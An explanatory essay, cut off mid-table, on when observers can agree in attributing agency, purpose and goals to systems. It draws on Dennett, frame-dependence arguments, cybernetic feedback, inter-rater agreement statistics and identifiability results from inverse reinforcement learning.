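# Attributing agency, intention and purpose to observed systems: when observers can agree

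## What observers must settle before they call something an agent

To attribute agency to something is to claim that it acts in pursuit of a goal. People often make such claims about one another, and about dogs, companies and chess programs. Philosophers and scientists have argued for decades over which of these claims are true and which are only convenient ways of talking. They often use the household thermostat as an example because there is little doubt about how it works.

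A working thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the boiler on when the room is colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" is a fair summary, and a person who knows nothing about wiring can use it to predict what will happen when somebody leaves a window open. Suppose the thermostat breaks and sends out the same instruction, 20 degrees, whatever its input. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that an observer can credit the broken device with a goal too, "set the temperature to 20°". Nothing the device does will contradict that description. They add that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill. So anyone who wants to credit only the working thermostat with a goal needs a reason beyond the fact that the description fits its behaviour.

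Abel and colleagues use "agency" for the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, requires somewhat more of an intentional agent, which must act toward goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, while desires represent how things are to be or rank the ways they might be. An intention is a mental state that makes the difference to whether an act happens. In List's example, a committee member raises an arm to vote yes. The arm would stay down without the intention to vote yes, and it would go up with the same intention in other, similar circumstances. "Purpose" is a looser word for the goal that a behaviour serves, which may be somebody else's goal. A thermostat serves a family's purpose of keeping warm whether or not it has any aim of its own.

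An agent need not be conscious, in the sense of having experiences or feelings. List's definition of an agent does not mention consciousness. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give a bacterium that swims toward its food as their clearest case of an agent. They say the concept of agency lets researchers study behaviour without first settling what a conscious being is. A person can therefore hold, without contradiction, that a machine has goals but feels nothing.

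### Three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how people move between describing a mechanism and describing an agent. In *True Believers* (1981), he treats this as a choice among strategies for prediction, which he calls stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, roughly as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what its maker designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it, but if the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, this method fails and one has to go back to physics. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. In Dennett's example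 of a chess computer, one predicts that it will not take your knight because it "knows" that the capture would lose it a rook and does not want that.

To use the intentional stance, an observer first decides to treat the system as rational. The observer then works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and what it has had the chance to learn, and what it ought to want, and predicts the action that would serve those wants in light of those beliefs. When the system is a chess program, this seldom identifies a single move, but it typically narrows a great many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones, without the observer knowing any of the program's code.

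An intentional description describes a system in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions. The simplest alternative is a device description, which gives a rule from inputs to outputs without mentioning goals, such as "if the reading is below 20, close the switch." For a working thermostat, both descriptions yield the same predictions, and Dennett grants that an engineer can do without the intentional one.

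Dennett counts something as having beliefs if the strategy works on it "reliably and voluminously". He saw that the lectern in his lecture room seems to pass this test. He can treat it as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and he correctly predicts that it will not move. He disqualifies the lectern because he already knew what it would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the strategy gains him no predictive power. The broken thermostat fails for the same reason, since anyone who knows that its output never changes learns nothing more by attributing a wish to it.

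### Four questions

Dennett's test assumes that somebody has already chosen which thing to describe and which of its movements the description has to predict. Barandiaran and colleagues bring out these choices with three conditions for agency. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the active source of what it does, and regulate what it does according to some norm or goal. Abel and colleagues split the last condition into having a goal and adapting behaviour to it, which gives the observer four questions to answer.

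Observers must settle where the system ends. Barandiaran and colleagues rule out a gas in a container as an agent because only the container sets the gas's limits. A thermostat's limits are harder to settle. The box on the wall only opens and closes a switch, and the boiler heats the room. If the goal is a warm room, the system that pursues it is the box together with the boiler.

Observers must settle which events count as the system's own actions. When a cat draws her kitten close to warm it, the kitten benefits, but the mother does the moving. Nor is a cell acting when water passes through it by osmosis. It is harder to distinguish a person who falls off a cliff from one who dives, because gravity and the air govern both bodies in the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues address this case with a small model in which S is the state of the system and E is the state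 of its environment. Each affects the other, so the first two equations have the same form: dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E). A third equation, Δp = H(S), has no counterpart on the environment's side. It describes how the system changes p, which stands for some of the conditions under which the two interact. The diver's muscles change p from standing on rock to free fall, and the diver makes such changes systematically. The third equation holds only for short periods, so it fits a bird that glides on the wind and occasionally tilts a wing. What counts as an action still depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Cummins (2014), in *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, notes that if the observer takes the whole cat family as the system, the source of the kitten's warmth lies inside it.

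A goal is a candidate only if the system can fail to meet it. Barandiaran and colleagues call a standard that a system can fail to meet a norm. The laws of nature are not norms for planets, because planets cannot fail to obey them. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's own body, yet nobody calls it an action, because no norm applies to it. This criterion helps somewhat with the broken thermostat. If its goal is to send out the instruction "20 degrees", it cannot fail, because the goal just describes what it does. It can fail if its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, and a run of cold nights may show an observer that it does.

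Observers must also agree on which goal-free explanation a goal has to improve on. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes. One observer accepts that as adapting to a goal, while another replies that the device follows a single fixed rule and has never adapted to anything. They can't settle this without a goal-free explanation to compare with the goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a test for this comparison, called the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. They are united by the fact that the animal wanted food and did what it thought would provide it. A single mechanism explains everything the thermostat does, so by this standard, saying that it wants something adds nothing to the explanation.

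The observer's answers to these questions are framing assumptions. They specify the system's boundary, what counts as its action, the candidate goals, and the rival explanations. Abel and colleagues call much the same set a reference frame and argue that all four conditions for agency depend on it. Even if that claim is too strong, two people who answer the questions differently may well reach different conclusions about the same object.

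Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to produce its own boundary and norms, as a living cell does when it rebuilds its membrane. A thermostat would fail both requirements, because a factory makes its casing and a householder chooses its setting. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (September 2026) also concludes that a thermostat is not an agent, for a different reason. It treats the temperature setting as a minimal mandate, but the thermostat only compares one number with another and does not appraise what matters, so it counts as a "delegated system" rather than a delegated agent.

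Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, also say that a thermostat is not an agent, and they base this on how it processes information internally. They sort systems into classes. A Class I system maps input straight to output and keeps no memory. A Class II system has internal states but transforms its input by a fixed rule. In a Class III system, the rule changes with the system's own activity, which they argue is the least that agency requires. They place thermostats below Class III but seem unsure how far below. They list classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control is an engineer's term for on/off control.

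Dennett's own answer is a matter of degree. He is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he doubts that they are about heat, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different parts. So he imagines giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the job of choosing the fuel and buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes more natural to say that it has beliefs about the room it heats.

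Everyone in this dispute could explain how an ordinary thermostat works, and no further test of the device would make them agree. They differ on how much they require of an agent and where they look for it.

### What "reliable" can mean

Two observers who share their framing assumptions will probably describe a system in the same way. It is harder to say whether this agreement makes the description reliable, because people use "reliable" to mean at least three things: that independent observers agree on the description, that it predicts behaviour nobody has seen yet (especially in changed circumstances), or that the system really has the goal or belief described.

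Observers can agree on a prediction even when their method predicts badly. Dennett's example of a bad predictive strategy is astrology, which uses fixed rules to forecast a person's life from the date and hour of their birth. Two astrologers who apply the same rules to the same date and hour will produce the same forecast.

An electrician once told Dennett how to protect an underground water pump from lightning. He said that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so one should make another path more obvious to it. This description predicts where lightning will strike well enough to protect a pump, even though it isn't true that lightning wants anything and few people would say it does. Physics explains the discharge without referring to wants.

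A description can also be true for a time without predicting what a system does or winning observers' agreement. Kagan and colleagues remark that a brain does not lose its capacity for agency because the body cannot carry out an intended movement. If a paralysed patient intends to raise her hand, the description "she intends to raise her hand" is true, but it predicts a movement that never comes, and the people around her may well disagree about whether she intends anything at all. Watching her for longer in the same situation would not help, but if she is given a keyboard that follows her eyes, the prediction may begin to succeed. Giving her the keyboard is an intervention, a deliberate change to a system's situation made to see which description still predicts its behaviour.

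Dennett and List disagree about whether describing a system as an agent can predict its behaviour well and still be false. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in great quantity is a believer, and there is no further fact to find. The lightning example would not count against his view, because the strategy works only a little there. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats the stance's success as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. In practice both would start by checking whether the description predicts the system's behaviour, but List can allow that a system the stance predicts very well might have no goals, which Dennett's definition rules out.

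Agreement is the easiest of the three to put a number on, though the obvious number is misleading. Two people who sort things at random will match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It equals 1 when the observers agree on everything and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Say that two observers watch 100 short clips of moving shapes and sort them into purposeful and not purposeful. Each calls 70 of them purposeful, and they give the same verdict on 80. Those totals fix the rest:

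| | B: purposeful | B: not purposeful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: purposeful | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A: not purposeful | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

If each observer had assigned the same number of each label without looking at the clips, both would have said "purposeful" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of them and "not purposeful" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, so the observers' 80% agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

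The same 80% agreement can produce very different kappas. If each observer had called 50 clips purposeful, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. If each had called 90 purposeful, chance agreement would have been 0.82 and kappa about −0.11, slightly worse than guessing. This matters for agency because some observers see purpose nearly everywhere. If two people call all 100 clips purposeful, they agree perfectly, but kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Their ratings don't show that they can tell one kind of clip from the other.

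Kappa also doesn't show why the observers disagreed about the other 20 clips. One of them may have missed something on the screen, or both may have seen the same movement, but one counted any drift toward a target as an action while the other waited for the shape to steer around an obstacle. Showing the clips again may resolve the first kind of disagreement, but to resolve the second, the observers have to compare their framing assumptions.

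## Does purpose belong to the system or to the description?

When two observers find that their framing assumptions differ, one of them may be mistaken about the system, or neither may be, because nothing in the system favours one description over the other. Philosophers and scientists have argued about this since at least the 1940s. Some think a purpose is a fact about how a system works, which an observer can discover or miss. Others think purposes exist only in observers' descriptions.

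### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to give purpose a place in science by defining it from the outside. They considered only an object's input (any outside event that changes it) and its output (any change it produces in its surroundings), setting aside its materials and internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, and called it active when the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", where a goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event.

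By this definition a torpedo that steers toward a ship is purposeful and a clock is not. Somebody built the clock for a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. The torpedo works by negative feedback: the gap between its heading and the target controls how it steers. In a simplified version, each correction removes a fixed fraction k of the error:

new error = (1 − k) × old error

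If the torpedo points 10 degrees wide of the ship and k is 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 degrees and then to 2.5. If k is 2.5, the torpedo overshoots to 15 degrees on the other side, then to 22.5 degrees on the first side, and keeps swinging wider until it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, move in much this way. Such a patient has no obvious trouble at rest, but if he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

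The example supports identifying purpose by feedback rather than by final conditions. Although the water ended up on the floor, an observer could tell from the direction of the man's corrections that he was trying to drink.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague. They answer that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation, because a person who reaches for a glass chooses the goal and the muscles follow. If so, people have purposes, but the torpedo chose nothing, and all it clearly shares with the person is the pattern of correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues are also inconsistent about feedback. They write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it, yet they count a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too quick for any signal from the frog to correct it.

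The philosopher Richard Taylor thought the definition was far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, a motionless object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. He also noted that the definition depends on the word "correlation", which nobody had defined. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation.

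The definition is broad enough to include a toy car whose spring drives it across the floor until the spring runs down and the car stops beside a sofa. The car supplied its own energy and reached a final condition in a definite spatial relation to another object. The definition therefore allows an observer to interpret its behaviour as directed to the goal of standing beside the sofa. An observer can refuse to interpret it that way, but then the car is excluded by the observer's refusal rather than by the definition. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without implicitly relying on human purposes.

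Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. They listed his complaints about their criteria, their definition of behaviour, their use of "correlation" and their idea of a final condition, and remarked that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the paper. They also widened the class of purposeful things to include some that do not supply their own energy, such as a compass needle. At least observers then don't have to decide whether a thing supplies its own energy, which they might disagree about. The forum post *The Teleological Mechanism* gives the example of a plant, which seems passive if you consider the sunlight that feeds it and active if you consider the energy it has stored.

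Taylor's objection refutes a definition of purpose by final conditions, but it is much weaker against a definition by feedback, because an observer can test for feedback. If the observer turns the torpedo a little to the left, it will steer back toward the ship, while the toy car, turned the same way, will stop under the table instead of beside the sofa.

Feedback alone does not establish which goal a system has. *Analysis of Purposive Systems*, which the control theorist William Powers published in 1978, gives an answer that does not depend on the observer's interests. An engineer calls whatever the user wants from a machine its output. But Powers argues that a natural control system can be organised only around the effects of its actions on its own inputs, because consequences can matter to it only through those inputs.

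A thermostat is not a natural system, but it shows that an observer can be wrong about what a system controls. Suppose a family says that their thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees. If somebody puts a hot lamp next to it, the sensor reads 20 degrees and the boiler stays off, even though the room is cold. The thermostat keeps its sensor at 20 degrees, not the room. Because the family can be wrong about this, what the thermostat controls is a fact about the system and not just their description of it. Observers who agree on that fact can still disagree about whether to call the controlled condition a purpose.

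### Purposeless cells

In a passage that Cummins quotes, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that purposes belong to "the domain of descriptions" and that even living systems are purposeless. They described a cell as an autopoietic machine, a system that continually produces its own components. Their argument is roughly that we explain how the cell works by describing chemical processes that keep one another going, and none of these descriptions mentions an aim. An observer introduces aims by considering the cell in a wider context and saying what a process is for.

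Even if one can explain everything a cell does without mentioning aims, it doesn't follow that cells have none. One could list the position and speed of every water molecule in a harbour without mentioning waves, and the harbour would still have waves. Maturana and Varela also concede that talk of aims reveals a consistency in how the system operates, as an observer sees it. The observer doesn't invent that consistency, and because of it, someone who says "the bacterium is looking for sugar" can predict where it will swim.

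In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) distinguish the model that an observer builds of a system from the variables that the system itself uses to regulate its behaviour. Their example is the gut bacterium *E. coli*. When the temperature rises, it turns down the genes it needs for respiration, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. If the two changes no longer go together as before, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response to temperature. On this account, the anticipation is part of how the bacterium works, and an observer can describe it correctly or incorrectly. Horibe and Suzuki grant that observers still have to discover which variables a system uses, and that statistical measures of these variables are themselves descriptions from outside. Observers can therefore use the distinction to decide what to look for, but it does not guarantee that two of them will identify the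 same variables.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in 1966 that one should not liken an organism to a machine. Fuel passes through an engine and leaves its parts as they were, while food builds an organism's parts and keeps replacing them. The organism is therefore always the product of its own activity, and Jonas wrote that nothing in the world of machines does this.

This is a real difference between a cat and a torpedo, but inferring purpose from it requires the further premise that whatever keeps a self-producing system in existence is good for it, by a standard that nobody else had to supply. The premise is attractive because a cat that catches nothing dies, whereas a torpedo's miss is the navy's loss. But a flame also draws in the air that keeps it burning, and few people think that oxygen is good for the flame in the way that mice are good for the cat. Cummins says that Jonas dismisses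 the individuality of such things by intuition alone. Cummins also notes that the mechanism of the standard textbook bacterium, with one sensor and two ways of moving, is indistinguishable from something an engineer might design, and that no test separates goals a system generates from goals somebody has given it. People tell them apart by knowing the system's history.

Jonas also argues that only a living being can recognise life. In his view, people see striving in a cat because they strive themselves, and a mind without a body would see only matter in motion. If this is right, human observers might agree about cats because they resemble cats, and their agreement would be weaker evidence about the cat than it seems. Cummins accepts part of the argument. He thinks an alien intelligence could pick out tornadoes and flames as persisting things, but he is less sure that it could recognise an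 agent.

### The kitten and the family

Cummins develops his own view through the example of a cat warming her kitten. If the kitten is the system, the movement comes from outside it, but if the family is the system, the same movement comes from inside and serves one of the family's needs. The family then meets every condition that Barandiaran and colleagues set, if it counts as an individual.

Cummins admits that a mother and her kittens may be a poor candidate for an individual, which would weaken the example. Another weakness is that "the kitten moved itself" is false, and "the family warmed one of its members" is true or nearly true, wherever anyone draws the boundary. The two observers have answered questions about two different systems, and they could both be right. Cummins has shown that "was that an action?" has no answer until somebody says whose action it would be. This matters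 in practice because people often ask the question without saying whose action they mean, and then think they disagree.

A boundary can also enclose too much. Cummins says that Barandiaran and colleagues should not have asked about the whole body, because a Parkinsonian tremor arises when some smaller system within it begins to oscillate. He thinks it is a more serious confusion that they speak sometimes of the body and sometimes of the person.

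He also finds their definition circular. They say that an agent engages in modulating its relation to its environment, and "engages in" already suggests somebody who does it. The charge is fair against the sentence, but I think not against the equation behind it, which has no verb of action and states only that changes in p, the conditions of interaction, depend on S, the state of the system. However, someone still has to decide which variables go into S, and that decision raises the question of the system's boundary again.

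Samengo (2017) uses physics to make the same point about boundaries in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. She calls a process goal-directed when many different starting states lead to the same few final ones, as when a football that starts anywhere in the stadium ends up in the net. Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being who guards a small door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. If there are ten molecules and each can start in either chamber, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible starting arrangements, but only one final arrangement, with all ten on the left. The gas has lost log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of entropy, a measure of how many arrangements remain possible. An observer who ignores the demon can say that the gas "wants" to shrink.

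Under the laws of physics, information about the starting arrangement cannot disappear, so those 10 bits have gone into the demon's memory. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the entropy stays the same and there is no goal left to attribute. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the system's boundary.

Samengo thinks attributing a goal is worthwhile when it gives a short description with few errors, so she doesn't treat all cuts as equally good. An observer can choose any cut, but the choice doesn't change how the gas behaves. Suppose the demon works only on weekdays. On Saturday the molecules drift back, and an observer who believes that the gas wants to shrink makes a bad prediction. To do better, the observer has to add a calendar to the description or notice the demon.

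Cummins also makes a claim about values. He thinks an observer can say, without taking sides, that a system maintains itself, but that anyone who calls it an agent takes sides and shows it at least slight empathy. He reasons that to call something an agent is to treat some of its relations with its surroundings as better for it than others, which means adopting its point of view. But an observer can know what is good for a system without sympathising with it. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic has to understand what the bacteria need, and she is trying to deprive them of it. Cummins is right that an observer must say what would count as success or failure for the system, and observers who care about different things may well give different answers.

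### Four claims about frames

Abel and colleagues generalise from cases like these, and take the four conditions for agency one at a time.

An observer first chooses where to draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a computer program that learns by trial and error, the observer can draw the boundary around the whole neural network or only its last few layers. Some of the quantities researchers use to describe the program, including which course of action is best for it, change with the boundary.

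The next question is which system is the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, one could call falling over something the wall did, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. Abel and colleagues rely here on a method for finding agents in a causal model, which is a diagram of what affects what. The result depends on which variables the modeller includes. In a diagram with only the ball and the wall, the ball looks like the source of the movement. If the modeller adds the operator's lever, the operator looks like the source instead. Abel and colleagues claim that in some cases one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another does not.

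On goals, they add to the broken thermostat example a result about reward functions, which score how well a system has done. If the function always gives zero, every behaviour scores the same, so whatever the system does is optimal. To rule out such empty goals, the observer needs another principle, such as that simpler goals are more likely. They conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed nearly always depends on a reference point "whose choice is arbitrary".

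Their claim about adaptation applies to the dispute over whether a thermostat with a fixed rule adapts. They quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it adapts to.

The argument as a whole then looks like this:

1. Given a boundary, a system has agency if it is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to the goal.
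2. To judge whether it meets any of these conditions, an observer must first make a choice that the system's behaviour does not settle.
3. So to judge whether a system has agency, an observer must first make such choices.

The conclusion that attributing agency depends on a frame follows and is important, but it is about how we judge agency. Abel and colleagues go on to say that the agency of any system is itself relative to a frame, which is a different claim. Reporting a table's length requires choosing a unit, but switching from inches to centimetres doesn't change the length. Someone who believes, as List does, that agency is a fact and successful prediction is only evidence for it could accept all three steps and still deny that agency is relative.

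The examples also support a weaker claim than the general one. Two plausible sets of variables can give different verdicts about the wall without doing so for every system. A healthy adult crossing a road may count as an agent under every plausible choice of variables, and a brick under none. Abel and colleagues don't count how often verdicts change with the frame, and they say that a precise definition of frames and a formal proof are still to come.

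### Relative to a frame, but not arbitrary

Kagan and colleagues object in a footnote that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and therefore not an objective feature of a system. Their objection assumes that nothing can be both relative to a frame and objective, but velocity is both. A passenger sitting on a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

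The classes that Kagan and colleagues propose also depend on where the observer draws the boundary, because they classify a system by the most complex information processing it contains. A thermostat alone falls into one of the lower classes. If the observer includes the householder, who learns from last winter's bills and changes the settings, the system contains a person and belongs in the highest class. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between a system and its surroundings are fuzzy, especially when one system sits inside another. They can still be right that the class is objective once someone has fixed the boundary, but Abel and colleagues could say the same of agency.

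The comparison with velocity makes Abel and colleagues' account look stronger than it is in one respect, because physicists have a rule for converting velocities between frames and nobody has one for agency. If one observer says "agent" and another says "mechanism", they can state their frames and see why they differ, but they can't yet calculate one verdict from the other.

An arbitrary choice of frame would threaten objectivity, and Abel and colleagues use the word "arbitrary" in their main claim and again about the source of action and about goals. None of the three steps above shows that the choice is arbitrary. That would take another premise, that there is never a good reason to prefer one frame to another, and they give no argument for it. They show that behaviour alone does not select a goal, but this doesn't imply that nothing else can. They mention several principles that might,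 including one they take from Dennett, that an observer should choose the frame that best predicts or explains. They also speak of "plausible" boundaries and "plausible" variables. If the choice were truly arbitrary, every boundary would be as plausible as every other, including one that enclosed half of the thermostat and some unrelated object nearby.

Dennett developed the idea of choosing by prediction in *Real Patterns* (1991). He asks when a pattern is really there in some data, and answers that it is there if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description. His example is a grid of 900 black and white dots that form a bar code, with alternating bars ten dots wide, to which a printer has added random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Anyone who knows the pattern needs only a short rule and a record of the errors.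 If each dot has a probability p of being wrong, the shortest record takes on average about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

With 1% of the dots wrong, that is about 73 bits. With 10% wrong it is about 422, and with 25% wrong about 730, which is still less than the full 900. At 50% it is 900, and there is no longer any bar code to find. A person who has never seen a bar code might miss the pattern at 10%, even though it is there.

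Dennett thinks beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind in what people do. In *True Believers* he imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone and have never thought of anyone as wanting anything. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they foresee each movement of his fingers and each vibration of his vocal cords. They would not see that he could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Dennett says they would be missing something perfectly objective. The example also counts against Maturana and Varela, because the Martians have a complete account of how the broker works that mentions no aims, and they still don't know something about him.

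This makes a pattern independent of any particular observer, but observers may still pick out different patterns. One person may prefer a simple description that is wrong about a tenth of the dots, and another a more complicated one that is wrong about a twentieth. Dennett accepts that two people could attribute different beliefs to the same man, and even predict different things, with no deeper fact to show which of them had identified his real beliefs. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. So prediction rules out many frames, but several may remain, and observers will choose among them by how much error they can tolerate.

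Donald Davidson thought that much of the agreement between observers comes from what they must assume before they begin. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) he imagines that a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl," naming another kind of two-masted boat. He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if he has good eyes and a clear view, it is more likely that he uses the word differently from you. What he says depends on both what he believes and what he means, and you can work out one only by assuming something about the other. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that other people are mostly consistent, and right about most things by your own standards. He thought that if an interpreter could not find a largely rational pattern in what a creature did, there would be no reason to say that it had beliefs at all, so he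 regarded charity as a requirement of interpretation rather than a kindness or a discovery about people.

If Davidson is right, shared standards of rationality limit what observers can attribute, which further narrows the choice of frames. He compared the remaining differences to those between the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Differences of that kind are harmless, but the comparison holds only when one interpretation can be translated into the other without loss. It does not apply to Dennett's two interpreters, because they make different predictions.

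Charity also makes agreement between interpreters weaker evidence, because part of the agreement comes from their shared assumption. An interpreter who assumes that a system is rational will describe it as rational if any such description fits, and a second interpreter who makes the same assumption will probably agree. Even Dennett's lectern counts as rational if it is described as wanting to stay where it is. Davidson avoided that result by requiring much more than consistency. In *Rational Animals* (1982) he considers a dog that chases a cat and barks up the wrong tree. Most people would say the dog believes that the cat is up that tree. Davidson asks whether it also believes that the cat is up the oldest tree in sight. Since nothing in the dog's behaviour could settle this, he doubts that it has beliefs at all. He thought that beliefs required language. Dennett requires only that the attribution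 predict well, so he would credit the dog with a belief if doing so predicted what it does next.

More argument might persuade one of them to change what he means by "belief", but neither would learn from it what the dog will do when the cat jumps down on the far side of the garden, or whether "it wants the cat" will predict that better than a list of the dog's reflexes. Conceptual argument can show that a definition covers toy cars, that two people are talking about different systems, or that "relative" does not mean "arbitrary", but it can't supply the behaviour that a frame has to predict. Nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "purpose" that *E. coli* reacts to warmth as a sign that oxygen will soon run short, or that the link weakens in descendants that live where warmth doesn't predict a shortage. Researchers had to learn this by changing the conditions and observing the bacteria.

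## What behaviour can and cannot prove about goals

Two observers may agree on where a system ends and which of its movements are actions, and still have to work out its goal. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each situation, and a program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, an observer tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. For example, a driver would find it hard to write down everything she cares about on the road, so engineers would like a car to learn it by watching her drive.

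Because researchers state the problem mathematically, they can prove how much an observer can learn about a system's goals from its behaviour. Most of the results are discouraging, but the proofs also show which assumptions an observer has to add.

### Wanting nothing explains everything

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions are compatible with a given behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. The observer knows the system's whole policy, the rule that gives its action in every state, and assumes that no other policy would earn it more reward. A reward function R fits the policy exactly when, for every alternative action,

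(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P contains the probabilities of moving between states when the system takes its actual action, and Q contains those probabilities when it takes the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total reward the system can expect from each state onward. The inequality therefore requires that the system could never gain by acting differently.

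If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the inequality always holds. Abel and colleagues rely on this zero-reward result, which means that even a mouse that runs straight to the cheese may want nothing.

Amin and Singh point out that behaviour also cannot reveal the units of reward. An agent that values four squares of a maze at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave just as it would if it valued them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They consider this harmless, like counting in cents instead of dollars. A more serious problem is that the observer may not have seen enough. Suppose an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through it whenever a shortest path allows. An observer can find out which by rearranging the walls. In Amin and Singh's example, one new maze shows that y is worth something to the agent, and another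 shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

An experimenter with complete control over an agent's surroundings can recover nearly everything about its goals. She offers the agent choices between pairs of squares and keeps only the winners, so ten rounds find the best of 1,024 squares. She finds the worst in the same way. Then she lets the agent choose between staying on some other square and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best square, that other square is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. A single maze reveals much less. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes whose squares were worth between 0 and 10, and the best estimate they could get from any one maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

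However, no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward, under which the agent wants nothing. Amin and Singh show that an agent that wants nothing may happen to behave exactly like one that wants cheese, so a method guaranteed to recognise indifferent agents would have to fail on others. They therefore require a method to succeed only with agents that want something. They also assume that the agent is perfectly good at getting what it wants, which is not true of people.

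### The same moves, opposite wishes

A man who eats a whole box of chocolates may want chocolate and be good at getting it, or he may want to lose weight and be bad at that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe such cases by splitting an agent into a reward R and a planner p. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

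Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line: let the planner produce π whatever reward it receives. An observer who assumes nothing about the planner can therefore attribute any goal whatever to the man. Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple:

| Pair | Reward | Planner | The man with the chocolates |
|---|---|---|---|
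| Rational | 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Wants to do exactly what he is doing at every moment |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces the same policy for any reward | Wants nothing and follows a fixed routine |

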